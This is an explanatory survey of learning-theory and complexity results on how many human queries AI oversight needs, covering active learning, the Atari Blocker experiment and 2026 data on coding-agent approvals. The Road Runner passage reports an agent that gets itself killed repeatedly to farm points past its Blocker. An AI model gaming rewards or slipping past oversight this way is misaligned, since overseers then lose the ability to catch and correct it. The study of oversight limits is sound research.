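# What impossibility and lower-bound results imply about the minimum cost of human oversight

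## How the human cost of oversight is counted

Human oversight of an AI system means that people check, correct or steer what the system does. People are slow compared with computers and their time costs money, so it matters how much human attention a given standard of safety or accuracy requires. Part of the answer comes from mathematical work in learning theory, which studies how a learner gets from examples to a general rule, and complexity theory, which studies the resources needed to solve or check problems. Researchers in both fields have proved that some tasks need at least a certain number of human answers whatever method is used, and that others are impossible however many answers people give.

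A *query* is one request for a human answer, and the *oversight cost* of a method is the number of queries (or of bits a human must read) it needs to reach a stated standard. A *lower bound* is a proof that every method in a stated model needs at least a certain number of queries on some problem in a stated class. An *upper bound* is a proof that a particular method needs at most a certain number. An extrapolation projects a measurement of one method in one setting onto another setting, and proves nothing about other methods. The sentence "supervising this agent would take a year of human labour" could mean any of these, and how worrying it is depends on which one is meant.

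### What a query can be

Dana Angluin's *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988) sets out the standard catalogue of questions a learner might put to a teacher. In a membership query, the learner asks whether one case falls under the unknown rule and gets back a single bit, yes or no. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete rule and asks whether it is right, and the teacher supplies a counterexample if it is wrong. In Angluin's poker example, "Does this hand beat that one?" is a membership query. "Does the first hand win exactly when it holds two or three cards of equal value?" is an equivalence query, which is much harder for a person to answer. Angluin doubted that human experts could answer equivalence queries reliably and suggested testing the proposed rule on random cases instead.

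Work on AI oversight uses a wider range of units. A label answers a membership query and yields one bit, as does a comparison, where a person picks the better of two outputs. In a demonstration, a person performs the whole task, which conveys many bits but takes more effort. In an intervention, a person stops an action and may replace it with another. Letting an action proceed also counts as an answer, so a supervisor who watches 165 actions without intervening and stops the next has answered 166 queries. When a human checks a long argument, the natural unit is the number of bits read. For agents that can ask a mentor what to do, theorists also track regret, the gap between the mentor's results and the agent's.

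These units don't convert to hours or money at a fixed rate, but the totals can be large. ImageNet, the image collection behind much of the progress in computer vision in the 2010s, holds about 15 million labelled pictures. Labelling it took 48,940 paid annotators more than two years, according to *Interactive Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2023).

### Counting the possible answers

One of the two arguments behind almost every lower bound is counting. Suppose the right rule is one of 1,000 candidates, and the learner can ask only yes/no questions. Nine questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences of answers. A method that receives the same answers chooses the same rule, so after nine questions it can reach at most 512 rules and must miss at least 488 candidates. Ten questions have 1,024 possible sequences, which is enough to cover all 1,000. In general, k answers separate at most 2^k possibilities,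 so identifying one of N rules takes at least log₂ N answers.

The minimum number of yes/no answers needed to pick out one candidate grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so a million candidates need only 20 answers. If the candidates are all the distinct rules that can be written in a million bits, the minimum can be as high as a million answers. Richer answers lower the minimum. A choice among eight options carries three bits, as much information as three yes/no answers.

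Some methods reach the lower bound. Angluin's majority-vote strategy proposes a rule that classifies each case the way most of the remaining candidate rules do. Any counterexample then eliminates at least half of the candidates, so about log₂ N proposals are enough. This upper bound depends on a teacher who will consider a combined rule that was not among the original candidates and find a counterexample to it. Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, studied learning from yes/no questions only and proved that always asking the question that splits the remaining candidates most evenly takes at most a constant times log N queries, provided the questions and rules together satisfy certain geometric conditions.

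More queries are needed when people sometimes answer wrongly. The simplest remedy Nowak considers is to ask each question many times and take the majority answer. For 95% confidence that the verdicts on ten questions are all right, his formula gives 34 repetitions of each question, or 340 queries, if a person errs 10% of the time. At a 40% error rate, it gives 530 repetitions, or 5,300 queries. These are upper bounds for a crude method. Nowak also gives a better method, which weights the candidates by how well they fit the answers so far and brings the number of queries back to a constant times log N. Both methods rely on errors being independent and each answer being more likely right than wrong, so repeating a question doesn't help if a person misreads the case the same way every time.

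### Two worlds with the same answers

Counting often gives a lower bound that is far too low. Suppose that exactly one of 1,024 actions is forbidden, and the learner can only ask whether a particular action is the forbidden one. Counting gives a minimum of ten answers, but the learner needs 1,023 in the worst case.

Angluin proves this with an indistinguishability argument. In it, a teacher has not yet decided which action to forbid and answers "no" to every question. Each answer rules out one action, and any remaining action could still be the forbidden one. After 1,022 questions, two actions remain. The correct behaviour depends on which of them is forbidden, but the questions and answers so far are the same in both cases. A method that stops here must therefore do the same thing in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

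The gap between 10 and 1,023 comes from which questions the learner may ask. Asking "Is the forbidden action among these 512?" would halve the list, but the learner is not allowed to ask it. Angluin points out that one question of another type would end the search, "Does this set contain everything that is forbidden?", because a teacher who answers "no" must name a forbidden action outside the set. A lower bound for one type of question therefore does not carry over to another, and anyone who quotes one should list the permitted questions.

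Statisticians have turned the argument into general tools. Le Cam's method uses two hypotheses that are hard to tell apart, and Fano's method uses many. In their original form, these tools suit a learner who receives data passively. *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction* (Chen, Foster and colleagues, 2024) describes them and extends them to a learner who chooses its own questions and so affects how informative each answer is. The textbook *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) bases its lower bounds on the same mechanism, pairs of models that look alike but require different decisions.

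Accepting some mistakes can greatly reduce the number of labelled examples an overseer needs. Suppose she tolerates a share ε of mistakes and the actions are drawn at random from a fixed source. Angluin shows that a number of examples proportional to log N is then enough for the one-forbidden-action problem, for any fixed ε and any fixed level of confidence. A forbidden action that comes up often will appear in the sample, and one that comes up rarely causes few mistakes. This guarantee doesn't help an overseer who fears a rare catastrophe, because it allows mistakes on rare actions.

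### For every method, some hard problem

The order of the words in a lower bound matters. What the proofs establish is that for every method there is some problem on which it needs many queries. The reverse, that there is some problem on which every method needs many queries, is false for a dull reason: whatever the problem, some method happens to print the right answer without asking anything. Chen and colleagues write the quantity of interest as

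min over methods of ( max over problems of Cost(method, problem) ),

the cost of the best method on the problem that suits it worst. To bound this from above, one exhibits a method. To bound it from below, one has to deal with every method anyone might invent, which is why the two arguments above never look inside the method.

The size of this worst case depends on how rich the *hypothesis class* is, meaning the set of rules the learner must choose from. The usual measure is the *VC dimension* d, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "everything above some cutoff is forbidden" have d = 1, because they can label one number either way but can never forbid the lower of two numbers and allow the higher. (Binary search finds such a cutoff with few queries.) Rules that forbid an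 interval have d = 2, because no interval contains the outer two of three numbers and misses the middle one.

A class with VC dimension d can label some set of d inputs in every possible way. A learner that has seen the labels of only half these inputs can't distinguish between the possible labelings of the rest, so it can do no better than guess on them. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) states the classical result that, with n labels on randomly drawn cases, the best achievable worst-case error is d/n, up to a constant factor. Reaching error ε therefore takes on the order of d/ε labels, or about 100,000 for d = 1,000 and ε = 1%, ignoring constants. The class with one forbidden action among 1,024 has a VC dimension of 1, which fits the few labels it needs when the overseer tolerates some error. It needs 1,023 yes/no queries only if she tolerates no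 error.

Bousquet and colleagues also explain why the worst case may be too pessimistic. In the classical result, the hard source of cases can change with the number of labels, so one source is bad for a learner with 100 labels and a different one for a learner with 1,000. *On the Learning Curves of Revenue Maximization* (2026), which concerns sellers who learn what price to charge, also distinguishes this from a lower bound for a fixed source, which requires a single instance that stays hard at every sample size. Bousquet and colleagues proved that for a fixed source, leaving aside degenerate classes, the error either falls exponentially, falls like 1/n in the number of labels n, or has no guaranteed rate. Every finite class with at least three rules is in the exponential group, where halving the error takes a fixed number of extra labels instead of twice as many labels in total.

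An overseer normally faces one source of cases, so she may well see the faster rate. But the constants in that rate depend on the source, which she does not know, so she cannot use the theorem to decide when to stop asking. The worst case is also more realistic than it sounds if the supervised system is searching for cases that its overseer gets wrong.

### Limits of computation, and help from a prover

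Both arguments so far concern information, and they hold even for a learner with unlimited computing power. Other limits concern computation, where the answers contain enough information but no learner can extract it in a reasonable time. Nowak notes that finding the best possible sequence of questions is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in general, so he studies a greedy shortcut. Angluin's *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* shows that if certain cryptographic problems, such as inverting RSA encryption, are intractable, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn to predict arbitrary Boolean formulas, even if it may ask about any input it likes. A large quantum computer would break RSA, and the proofs that rest on it would no longer apply, but nine bits would still be too few to distinguish 1,000 rules.

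Computation can also work in the overseer's favour, because checking an answer often takes far less work than finding it, as with a sudoku. Complexity theorists study a *prover*, a powerful party that is not trusted, and a *verifier*, a weaker party that checks the prover's claims. Interaction between the two can extend what the verifier is able to check. Suppose a colour-blind verifier has two balls that look identical to her, and a prover claims they differ in colour. She hides them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether she swapped. If the balls are alike, the prover can only guess, and his chance of being right 20 times running is less than one in a million. Twenty correct one-bit answers therefore give her good evidence of a difference she cannot see. Whether such a scheme helps with AI depends on what the human verifier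 can check for herself and how much she has to read to do so.

### The Atari intervention experiment

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) measured how much human time close supervision takes in practice. An agent trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error with a numerical reward, normally has to cause a harm before it learns to avoid it. The four researchers asked whether a human could prevent every such harm during training. A person watched a slowed-down Atari game frame by frame for about four and a half hours, blocked each action he judged catastrophic, substituted a safe one and gave the agent a penalty. Two of the researchers did the watching. The team then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the human's decisions, and let it supervise the agent at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

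Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the researchers defined some. The agent caused a catastrophe if it moved the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shot its own barriers in Space Invaders, or lost a life on the first level of Road Runner. The overseer could prevent each of these at the last moment, so didn't need to be good at the game. Without oversight, the agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game.

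With the Blocker in place, agents caused no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders. The Pong Blocker even stopped an agent that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. Agents that received a large penalty but were not blocked kept causing catastrophes in all three games. In Pong, this happened because the network kept forgetting what it had learned.

Road Runner went less well. An early Blocker worked until about 16 million frames into training. The agent then learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen for the Coyote to kill it, so that it could repeat part of the first level and collect more points. The Blocker did not recognise this kind of death. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in its 20,000 training labels, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20. In the end, oversight reduced deaths from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001 but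 did not eliminate them.

To estimate the human labour, Saunders and colleagues used the formula

C = t_human × ρ × N_cat,

where t_human is the time a person needs per observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N_cat is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs to see. For Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, a little under four and a half hours. But once the agent has learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rises to about 100,000. Had the agent been that careful from the start, the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of watching around the clock. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms, they reckoned that an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the ledges it could fall from, and that a human would need at least a year to oversee them. They concluded that their implementation would not scale.

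ρ adds so much to human labor because the human spends nearly all of the time confirming what anyone would have guessed. An answer that comes out "safe" 165 times in 166 carries only about a twentieth of a bit of information, so the roughly 20,000 answers in Pong carried about 1,000 bits altogether. At one catastrophe in 100,000, each answer carries less than a five-thousandth of a bit.

The 110 days and the year are extrapolations about one method, and neither is a lower bound. N_cat depends on how quickly a 2017 image classifier learned, ρ depends on the agent, and the human didn't have to watch every frame. Saunders and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the human time, including agents that seek out catastrophes early, humans who explain why an action is bad, and a system that calls the human only near danger. They note that such a system must never miss a new kind of catastrophe.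 Proofs are needed to establish whether any method can meet that condition, and with how many queries.

### How people answer in 2026

The arithmetic above also assumes that the human looks at each case and answers correctly. AI coding agents now provide a large-scale test of this assumption, because many of them ask developers for permission before running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests, though they reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Most requests are harmless, so the high approval rate alone is little evidence that users review carelessly. The company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Testers refused that command 13.6% of the time overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a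 session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these figures to justify handing the approvals to an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had no code of their own at risk. A survey of 203 developers found a similar but less stark pattern. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) report in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that 61% of those who carefully review most or all of an agent's code still often approve some type of action without close review.

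*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) measures interruptions in logs that open-source developers agreed to share. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and objected to its output afterwards in about 46%, while the agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3%. As users gain experience, they seem to shift from approving each action to letting the agent run and interrupting when needed. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers the company's own users, the share of sessions on full automatic approval rises from roughly 20% among newcomers to over 40% among the most experienced, and interruptions rise from 5% of turns to around 9%.

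The 13.6% figure is a problem for the theory because repeating a question and taking the majority answer works only if each answer is more likely right than wrong, and the testers were wrong on 86% of dangerous commands. A panel of such reviewers voting by majority would approve nearly every dangerous command, and a larger panel would do so more reliably. Their refusals still provide some information, since people refuse only about 3% of ordinary requests, but using it would take many independent reviewers for each command. The standard models also assume that a reviewer's thousandth answer is as accurate as the first. If accuracy drops from 17% to 5% within one session, a method that uses fewer questions may get more accurate answers to them.

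## Choosing which examples a human labels

In the Atari experiment, the human labelled frames in the order the game produced them, and nearly all of them were safe. *Active learning* aims to reduce the number of labels needed by having the learning algorithm select which cases a person labels from a large unlabelled pool, which takes almost no effort to collect. In *passive learning*, the cases are chosen at random. The savings from active learning can range from nearly all of the labels to none, depending on the kind of rule being learned and how consistently people label.

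### Thresholds and intervals

Suppose an AI agent shops for a user who would object to any purchase above a certain price but has never stated that limit. If she labels purchases chosen at random, the agent learns only that the limit lies between the most expensive purchase she allowed and the least expensive she refused. After n labels, roughly one future purchase in n falls into that gap, so an error of ε takes about 1/ε labels, or 1,000 at ε = 0.001. An active learner sorts the pool by price and asks about the purchase in the middle. Her answer settles half of the pool, and the learner repeats the process on the other half. After ten labels, only about one purchase in 1,000 is still in doubt. This binary search needs about log₂(1/ε) labels, which Zhu calls an exponential speedup over random labelling. By the counting argument, no method can do much better.

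Binary search works because one answer settles many others. If the user refuses a purchase of $500, she would also refuse one of $600. Many rules have no such order. Suppose a company's agent may restart a server at any time except during a backup, and nobody has written down when the backup runs or whether there is one. The day is divided into 999 equal slots of just under a minute and a half, restarts are equally likely in each, and the backup, if it exists, fills exactly one. This is the problem of the one forbidden action, except that there may be nothing to find. Each "fine" rules out only one slot. A learner that misses the backup has an error of 1/999, slightly more than 0.001. In the worst case it therefore needs all 999 labels, and choosing the questions saves almost none.

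Sanjoy Dasgupta proved in 2005 that even an active learner needs on the order of 1/ε labels to learn intervals to error rate ε. Hanneke and Yang recount in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) that he also found most rules of interest in learning theory behave like intervals, with few behaving like thresholds.

Nearly all of these labels go into finding the first forbidden case. Once the learner knows one moment when the backup is running, it can find the start and end with two binary searches, which take about 20 more labels in total. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2016) uses this drop from 1/ε to log(1/ε) to explain why learners run out of labels in practice when a class is rare.

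### The star number

Hanneke and Yang found that a property called the *star number* separates the two kinds of rule. It is defined using a base rule, such as "restarts are always fine", and a set of cases. Each case must have its own alternative rule, which disagrees with the base rule on that case and agrees with it on all the others in the set. The star number s of a hypothesis class is the size of the largest such set. Each case in that set needs its own query, because answers about the other cases can't distinguish its alternative rule from the base rule.

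For thresholds the star number is 2. Lowering or raising the limit slightly changes the verdict on the nearest purchase below or above it, and the verdict on a purchase further away changes only if a nearer one changes too. For intervals the star number is infinite, because an interval can be short enough to cover any single point and no others. If the backup lasts at least 1% of the day, about 14 minutes, the star number drops to between 200 and 202.

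When answers contain no errors and the class has infinitely many rules, Hanneke and Yang proved that every active learner needs at least

max( min(s, 1/ε), d, log(1/ε) )

labels in the worst case, up to a constant factor. They also gave methods that need at most about s × log(1/ε). So the cost grows with the logarithm of 1/ε if the star number is finite, and at least in proportion to 1/ε if it is infinite. Knowing that the backup takes at least 14 minutes lowers the 1/ε part of the bound from 1,000 to about 200 at ε = 0.001, and it stays near 200 however small ε gets.

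The star number is usually infinite, including for rules that draw a straight line through cases with two or more features and for any class that contains those rules, such as the rules a neural network can represent. But the worst case assumes an unhelpful source of data. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (Soltani Moakhar, Laoaron and colleagues, 2026) studies decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes/no tests. If all the cases lie along a diagonal, a tree can single out any one of them, as a short interval can. If the cases fill a regular grid and no path through the tree tests the same feature twice, the number of labels grows only with powers of the logarithm of the dataset's size.

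### When people disagree

The results so far assume that every answer is correct and that some rule in the class matches them all. Neither assumption is likely to hold when people judge an AI system's behaviour. Let η be the error of the best rule in the class, measured against the answers people give. It is above zero if reviewers contradict each other or if the class is too simple to express what they want. The learner can't count on an error below η, so ε now stands for the additional error the overseer accepts.

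In *Active Learning in the Non-Realizable Case*, Kääriäinen (2006) derived a lower bound for this situation by reducing it to a coin toss. For example, a content filter might receive messages of which 80% are easy and 20% are of one contested type, such as crude jokes about politicians. Reviewers split 52.5% to 47.5% on the contested type, and the learner isn't told which side has the majority. The better rule matches the majority and has an error of 0.2 × 0.475, so η is just under 0.1. The other rule errs on a further 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 of all messages. If the overseer accepts slightly less excess error than that, the learner has to determine the majority view.

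Finding out takes many answers. In n answers, the majority exceeds an even split by 0.025n on average, while chance shifts the count by about √n/2. The two are equal at n = 400, and 95% confidence requires about 1,100 answers. In general, the majority's lead per answer is proportional to ε/η, so the number of answers needed is proportional to η²/ε². Choosing questions more cleverly doesn't help, because it is already clear what to ask about and the difficulty comes from noise in the answers.

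A passive learner needs about five times as many labels here, 5,400, because only one in five random messages is of the contested type. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (2008) generalises both counts to a class of VC dimension d. On some source of cases, every active learner needs on the order of d × η²/ε² labels, and the corresponding lower bound for passive learners is d × η/ε². The bounds differ by a factor of η because an active learner can stop requesting labels for cases whose answer is obvious.

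Training reviewers better solves only part of the problem. Kääriäinen also showed that the number of labels needed can be of order 1/ε² even when every label is correct, if the true rule lies outside the class of rules the learner can choose from (recounted in Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy, *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention*, 2021). Suppose the learner must either allow all messages of a certain type or forbid them all, and close to half of them are harmful. To choose, it must estimate the harmful share, and each labelled message is again like a coin toss.

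### Hanneke's theorem

These lower bounds left open whether an active learner could reduce the number of labels by the factor η for every class. Known methods multiplied the number of labels by an extra factor, usually the *disagreement coefficient*, which is the share of cases on which nearly equivalent rules disagree, divided by how far apart those rules are. In the backup example, each rule that forbids one slot differs from "always fine" on only 1/999 of restarts, but together these rules cover the whole day, so the coefficient is 999. A method that multiplies η²/ε² by this coefficient needs fewer labels than passive learning only if the coefficient is below 1/η, which is 10 for η = 0.1.

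In 2025 Steve Hanneke removed the factor. Hanneke, in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, proved that for every class the leading term of the cost is smaller than in passive learning, by a factor proportional to η. Cohen, Erez and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Agnostic Multiclass Classification*, a paper of which Hanneke is a co-author, give the formula. With logarithmic factors dropped, and for ε well below η, the two costs are

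active: d × η²/ε² + d/ε

passive: d × η/ε².

With d = 100, η = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, and ignoring constants, the first active learning term is 100 × 0.01/0.0001 = 10,000 labels and the second is 100/0.01 = 10,000, for a total of 20,000. Passive learning needs 100 × 0.1/0.0001 = 100,000. Choosing the examples therefore cuts the number of labels by a factor of five, whereas counting only the first term would give a factor of ten. The two terms are equal when ε = η², and the second shrinks relative to the first as ε decreases. At ε = 0.001, active learning needs 1.1 million labels and passive learning needs 10 million.

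Hanneke's method needs at most 20,000 labels. The lower bound for all active learners is 10,000, so apart from constants and logarithms, no method can do much better on every problem with these values. The 100,000 is a limit on all passive methods. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (2026) gives an algorithm that matches the known lower bound for passive learning, which settles the number of labels it needs up to constant factors at every fixed η.

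The d/ε term counts the labels used to search for rare regions. A term of this kind is unavoidable when the star number is infinite. An overseer who knows only that η is at most 0.1 may face a problem with no noise, where the lower bound of 1/ε still holds.

### Are well-chosen questions exponentially cheap?

The threshold example suggests that well-chosen questions can exponentially reduce the number of labels needed. This holds more generally when the star number is finite, the right rule is in the class, and each answer is right more often than wrong by a fixed margin. In Hanneke and Yang's bounds for this kind of noise, the number of labels grows with 1/(1 − 2β)², where β is the chance of a wrong answer. This factor is 1.6 for reviewers who err 10% of the time and 25 for those who err 40% of the time, and it doesn't grow as ε shrinks.

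An exponential saving in labels can also survive arbitrary noise, as long as the overseer accepts an error ε of the same order as η, where the learner is about as accurate as the reviewers are consistent. When ε equals η, the noise term d × η²/ε² is only d. *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (Price and Zhou, 2023) gives an algorithm that reaches such an error with at most about log N times as many queries as the best possible algorithm for the same N rules and the same source of cases, and shows that beating this overhead in general is NP-hard. Below η, each halving of ε quadruples the noise term. With d = 100 and η = 0.1, it grows from 100 labels at ε = 0.1 to 10,000 at ε = 0.01.

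For most oversight of AI systems, choosing which examples a human labels does not greatly reduce the number of labels needed, because the rules are rich enough to have infinite star numbers and people disagree about the hard cases.

*Active Learning* (2020), a survey, reports that active learning has clearly reduced the number of labels in noisy settings, although sceptics conclude that choosing questions is pointless once answers are noisy. The survey also notes, correctly, that binary search works badly with even a little noise. One wrong answer sends plain binary search into the wrong half for good, but other methods recover from wrong answers. Kääriäinen's statement that "exponential savings should not be expected in realistic models of active learning" is also true, but it doesn't rule out smaller savings, and a saving by a factor of ten or twenty is still worth having.

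Hanneke's theorem refutes the general claim that noise makes active learning useless. The ratio of labels needed by active learning to those needed by passive learning is proportional to η, so the saving is large when reviewers mostly agree and shrinks as η approaches one half. The sceptics are closest to being right when reviewers split almost evenly on every case, because active and passive learners then need about the same number of labels. At η = 0.4 the theorem gives a saving of perhaps a factor of 2.5, before constants and logarithms that could easily cancel it. All of these results also assume that errors average out, which a bias shared by all reviewers does not.

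### Finding rare harmful behaviour

Serious misbehaviour by a deployed AI system is typically rare. If it occurs in one case in 100,000 and nothing marks those cases in advance, a learner that can only request labels needs on the order of 100,000 labels to find the first example, however it chooses which cases to have labelled. At 0.8 seconds per label, the human labeller's pace in Pong, this takes about 22 hours.

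The 110 days that Saunders and colleagues estimated amount to 120 separate searches for a harmful case, one for each example the Blocker needed. The lower bound supports only the first search. If the harmful cases form one connected region, a learner that has found one of them can look for the region's edges. The rule in Pong was even simpler, a threshold on the paddle's height, and a learner programmed to sort recorded frames by that height could have located the threshold with about 17 labels. The Blocker received only pixels and had to learn from examples that height mattered.

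Choosing which cases to label does the least to lower the bound when the system is harmless, because every label is then "fine" and none of them rules out harm elsewhere. If 3,000 randomly chosen cases contain nothing harmful, the overseer can be 95% confident that the rate of harm is below one in 1,000. Unless she knows something about where the harm might be, choosing the cases won't give her the same assurance with far fewer labels.

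Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that someone building a hate speech filter can find plenty of hate speech with a web search, whereas a random batch of text may contain none. They model such searches as a second type of query, in which a person looks for a case that all the remaining candidate rules get wrong. For k separate forbidden intervals and evenly spread cases, their method needs at most k + log₂(1/ε) searches, which is about 15 for five intervals at ε = 0.001. The number of ordinary labels it needs also grows only with powers of log(1/ε), but it grows with the cube of k.

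The theorem assumes that the person finds a counterexample whenever one exists, so the learner treats an empty search as proof that there are none. A tester who spends a week trying to provoke an AI system into harmful behaviour and fails has much weaker evidence. Searching is therefore an efficient way to learn the boundaries of a known kind of harm, but it cannot rule out kinds that nobody thought to look for.

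*Active Learning with Simple Questions* (2024) studies questions in which the learner picks a set of cases and asks whether they all have a given label. Questions of this type would have halved the list of forbidden actions, and about ten of them are enough to find the backup. A system administrator can answer "Is it always fine to restart the server before noon?" from memory. But a reviewer who has to read 500 transcripts before she can say that all of them are harmless answers fewer queries without reading any less.

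### Questions the learner invents

In everything above, the learner can choose only among real cases. Angluin's membership queries let it make up its own. Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, compared the two approaches for noise-free answers and found that using made-up cases sometimes greatly changes the number of labels needed and sometimes has no effect. At ε = 0.001, with constants dropped, the label counts are as follows.

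| Rule | Random cases | Chosen from real cases | Invented cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Interval | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Straight line in the plane | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 |

Invented points help so much with the straight line because of the space around the real cases. Suppose the real cases all lie on a circle. A line can separate any one of them from the rest, so a learner restricted to real cases has to check them one by one, like the slots in the backup example. But a line that cuts off a sliver of the circle also cuts off a much larger area outside it. The learner can ask about invented points in that area to find roughly where the line runs, then locate it more precisely with something like binary search. A short interval has no larger area attached to it, so the learner still has to ask about a point inside the interval to find it.

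It is an open question which other rules can be learned from few labels when the learner can invent questions. Wang and Dughmi conjecture that this depends on whether a fixed number of invented questions can always eliminate half of the remaining candidates. The learner still needs unlabelled real cases, because without them all the cases that matter could lie in a region it never asked about.

The theory also assumes that a person can answer the learner's questions. Wang and Dughmi note that invented inputs may be unnatural or hard to interpret, which is one reason researchers long considered the approach impractical. A point halfway between two images may be unrecognizable, so the reviewer's label would be close to random. Inventing inputs also doesn't help with the jokes about politicians, where the learner already has the right question but lacks a clear answer.

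### Letting the learner abstain

A learner can avoid requesting many labels that are close to coin tosses if it may abstain. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy assign a loss of 1 to a mistake and slightly less than ½, such as 0.49, to an abstention. A random guess has an average loss of ½, so abstaining is only slightly better than guessing. In the extreme case, the majority's lead is tiny on every message, and even the best rule has an error of just under ½. A learner that always abstains has a loss of 0.49, so it does at least as well as the best rule, to within ε, without requesting any labels.

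For thresholds under arbitrary noise, abstention provably reduces the number of labels needed from the order of 1/ε² to log²(1/ε). However, the bound also contains a factor of 1/p², where p is the gap between ½ and the penalty for abstaining. At a penalty of 0.49, this factor is 10,000, which cancels most of the reduction at ε = 0.001. At a penalty of 0.4, it is only 100.

Abstention also postpones some of the human work. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy suggest passing the declined cases to another source, such as an expert. If that source is a human, each abstention after training is a new query that isn't included in the bound on training labels. In the extreme case above, the learner refers every message to people who are themselves almost evenly split. The method rarely abstains when each answer is more likely to be right than wrong by a fixed margin and the best possible rule is in the class,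 so little work is postponed when people are reasonably reliable.

Under this scoring, a learner may still make some mistakes when it answers, which is a weaker requirement than never being wrong, but rare regions still require many labels. In the backup example with ε = 0.001, a learner with a loss of 0.49 for each abstention can abstain on two of the 999 slots and must ask about the other 997.

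## A learner that may say "I don't know" but may not be wrong

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) studies a learner that may abstain but fails if it gives a single wrong answer. In this model, called KWIK, cases arrive one at a time, and the learner either answers or says "I don't know". After each "I don't know", it receives the right answer. In oversight, a person would supply that answer, so each "I don't know" counts as one query.

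Unlike an active learner, a KWIK learner can't choose its cases. They can come from any source and may arrive in the worst possible order. Li, Littman and Walsh had in mind agents whose behaviour affects which cases they see next, which makes past cases a poor guide to future ones. They do assume that the right rule belongs to a known hypothesis class.

### A million rules, 999,999 requests

Suppose again that exactly one action is forbidden, this time out of a million. The learner has to ask about every new action, because either answer, "allowed" or "forbidden", could be wrong. In the worst case, it makes 999,999 requests, all answered "allowed", before it knows the rule. With N candidate rules of this kind, every method that never errs needs at least N − 1 requests in the worst case.

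If the answers it receives contain no errors, a learner needs at most N − 1 requests for any finite class of N rules. Li, Littman and Walsh's enumeration algorithm achieves this by keeping a list of all the rules that fit the answers so far. When the rules on the list all agree on a case, it gives their shared answer, and otherwise it asks for the correct one. Each answer to a disputed case eliminates at least one rule, so after N − 1 requests only the right one is left.

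The model lets the learner fail with some small probability, but this barely reduces the number of requests. A learner that may fail 1% of the time can skip any given question at most 1% of the time, because the action it skips could be the forbidden one. It still makes about 990,000 requests on average.

More surprisingly, learning the price limit can take just as many questions. Suppose the limit is a whole number of cents up to $10,000, which gives a million possibilities. Binary search would find it with 20 questions. But if each purchase costs one cent more than the last, the agent has to ask about nearly every one, because each might be the first to exceed the limit.

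### Answering every time

Littlestone's *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (1988) studies a learner that must always answer and finds out afterwards whether it was right. His halving algorithm applies Angluin's majority vote to each case as it arrives, so the learner makes no requests and at most log₂ N mistakes, which is 19 for a million rules.

This too is an upper bound for every finite class. For the price limit, it is also a lower bound for learners that don't randomise, because an adversary can present a purchase in the middle of the remaining range 19 times and declare the agent's answer wrong each time, whatever it is. For the forbidden action, the learner needs to make only one mistake, because it can allow everything until something turns out to be forbidden.

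### The price of the last mistake

Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, studied what happens between these extremes. Suppose the learner may make one mistake and starts with N = 1,000,000 candidate rules. For each case, it counts how many of the remaining rules predict yes and how many predict no. If the smaller group has fewer than 1,000 rules, the learner gives the larger group's answer. If that answer is wrong, fewer than 1,000 rules remain, and enumeration finds the right one with fewer than 1,000 requests. If both groups have at least 1,000 rules, the learner asks for the answer, which eliminates at least 1,000 rules. That can happen at most 1,000 times, so the total stays below about 2,000 requests, or 2√N.

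Lowering the cutoff after each request improves this to about √(2N). Suppose the learner is allowed a total of m requests and mistakes, with at most one mistake. It can risk a mistake that would leave m candidates, because m − 1 requests are enough to sort them out, so it asks only when the smaller camp has more than m rules. Each request lowers m by one. If m starts at 1,413, the first request eliminates at least 1,414 candidates, the second at least 1,413, and so on. Since 1 + 2 + … + 1,414 = 1,000,405, this is enough for a million rules. Sayedi and colleagues point out that the problem is equivalent to an old puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. With one egg you have to try every floor in turn, but with two you can skip floors until the first egg breaks.

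The 1,413 figure is an upper bound for every class of a million rules. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, proved that it is also a lower bound for price limits, again for learners that don't randomise. An adversary can force it by starting with a purchase of $14.14. If the agent buys without asking, it makes its one permitted mistake, and 1,413 possible limits remain, which take up to 1,412 requests to tell apart. If the agent asks, the answer is "fine", and the next purchase costs $14.12 more. By contrast, one permitted mistake removes the need for any requests in the case of the forbidden action.

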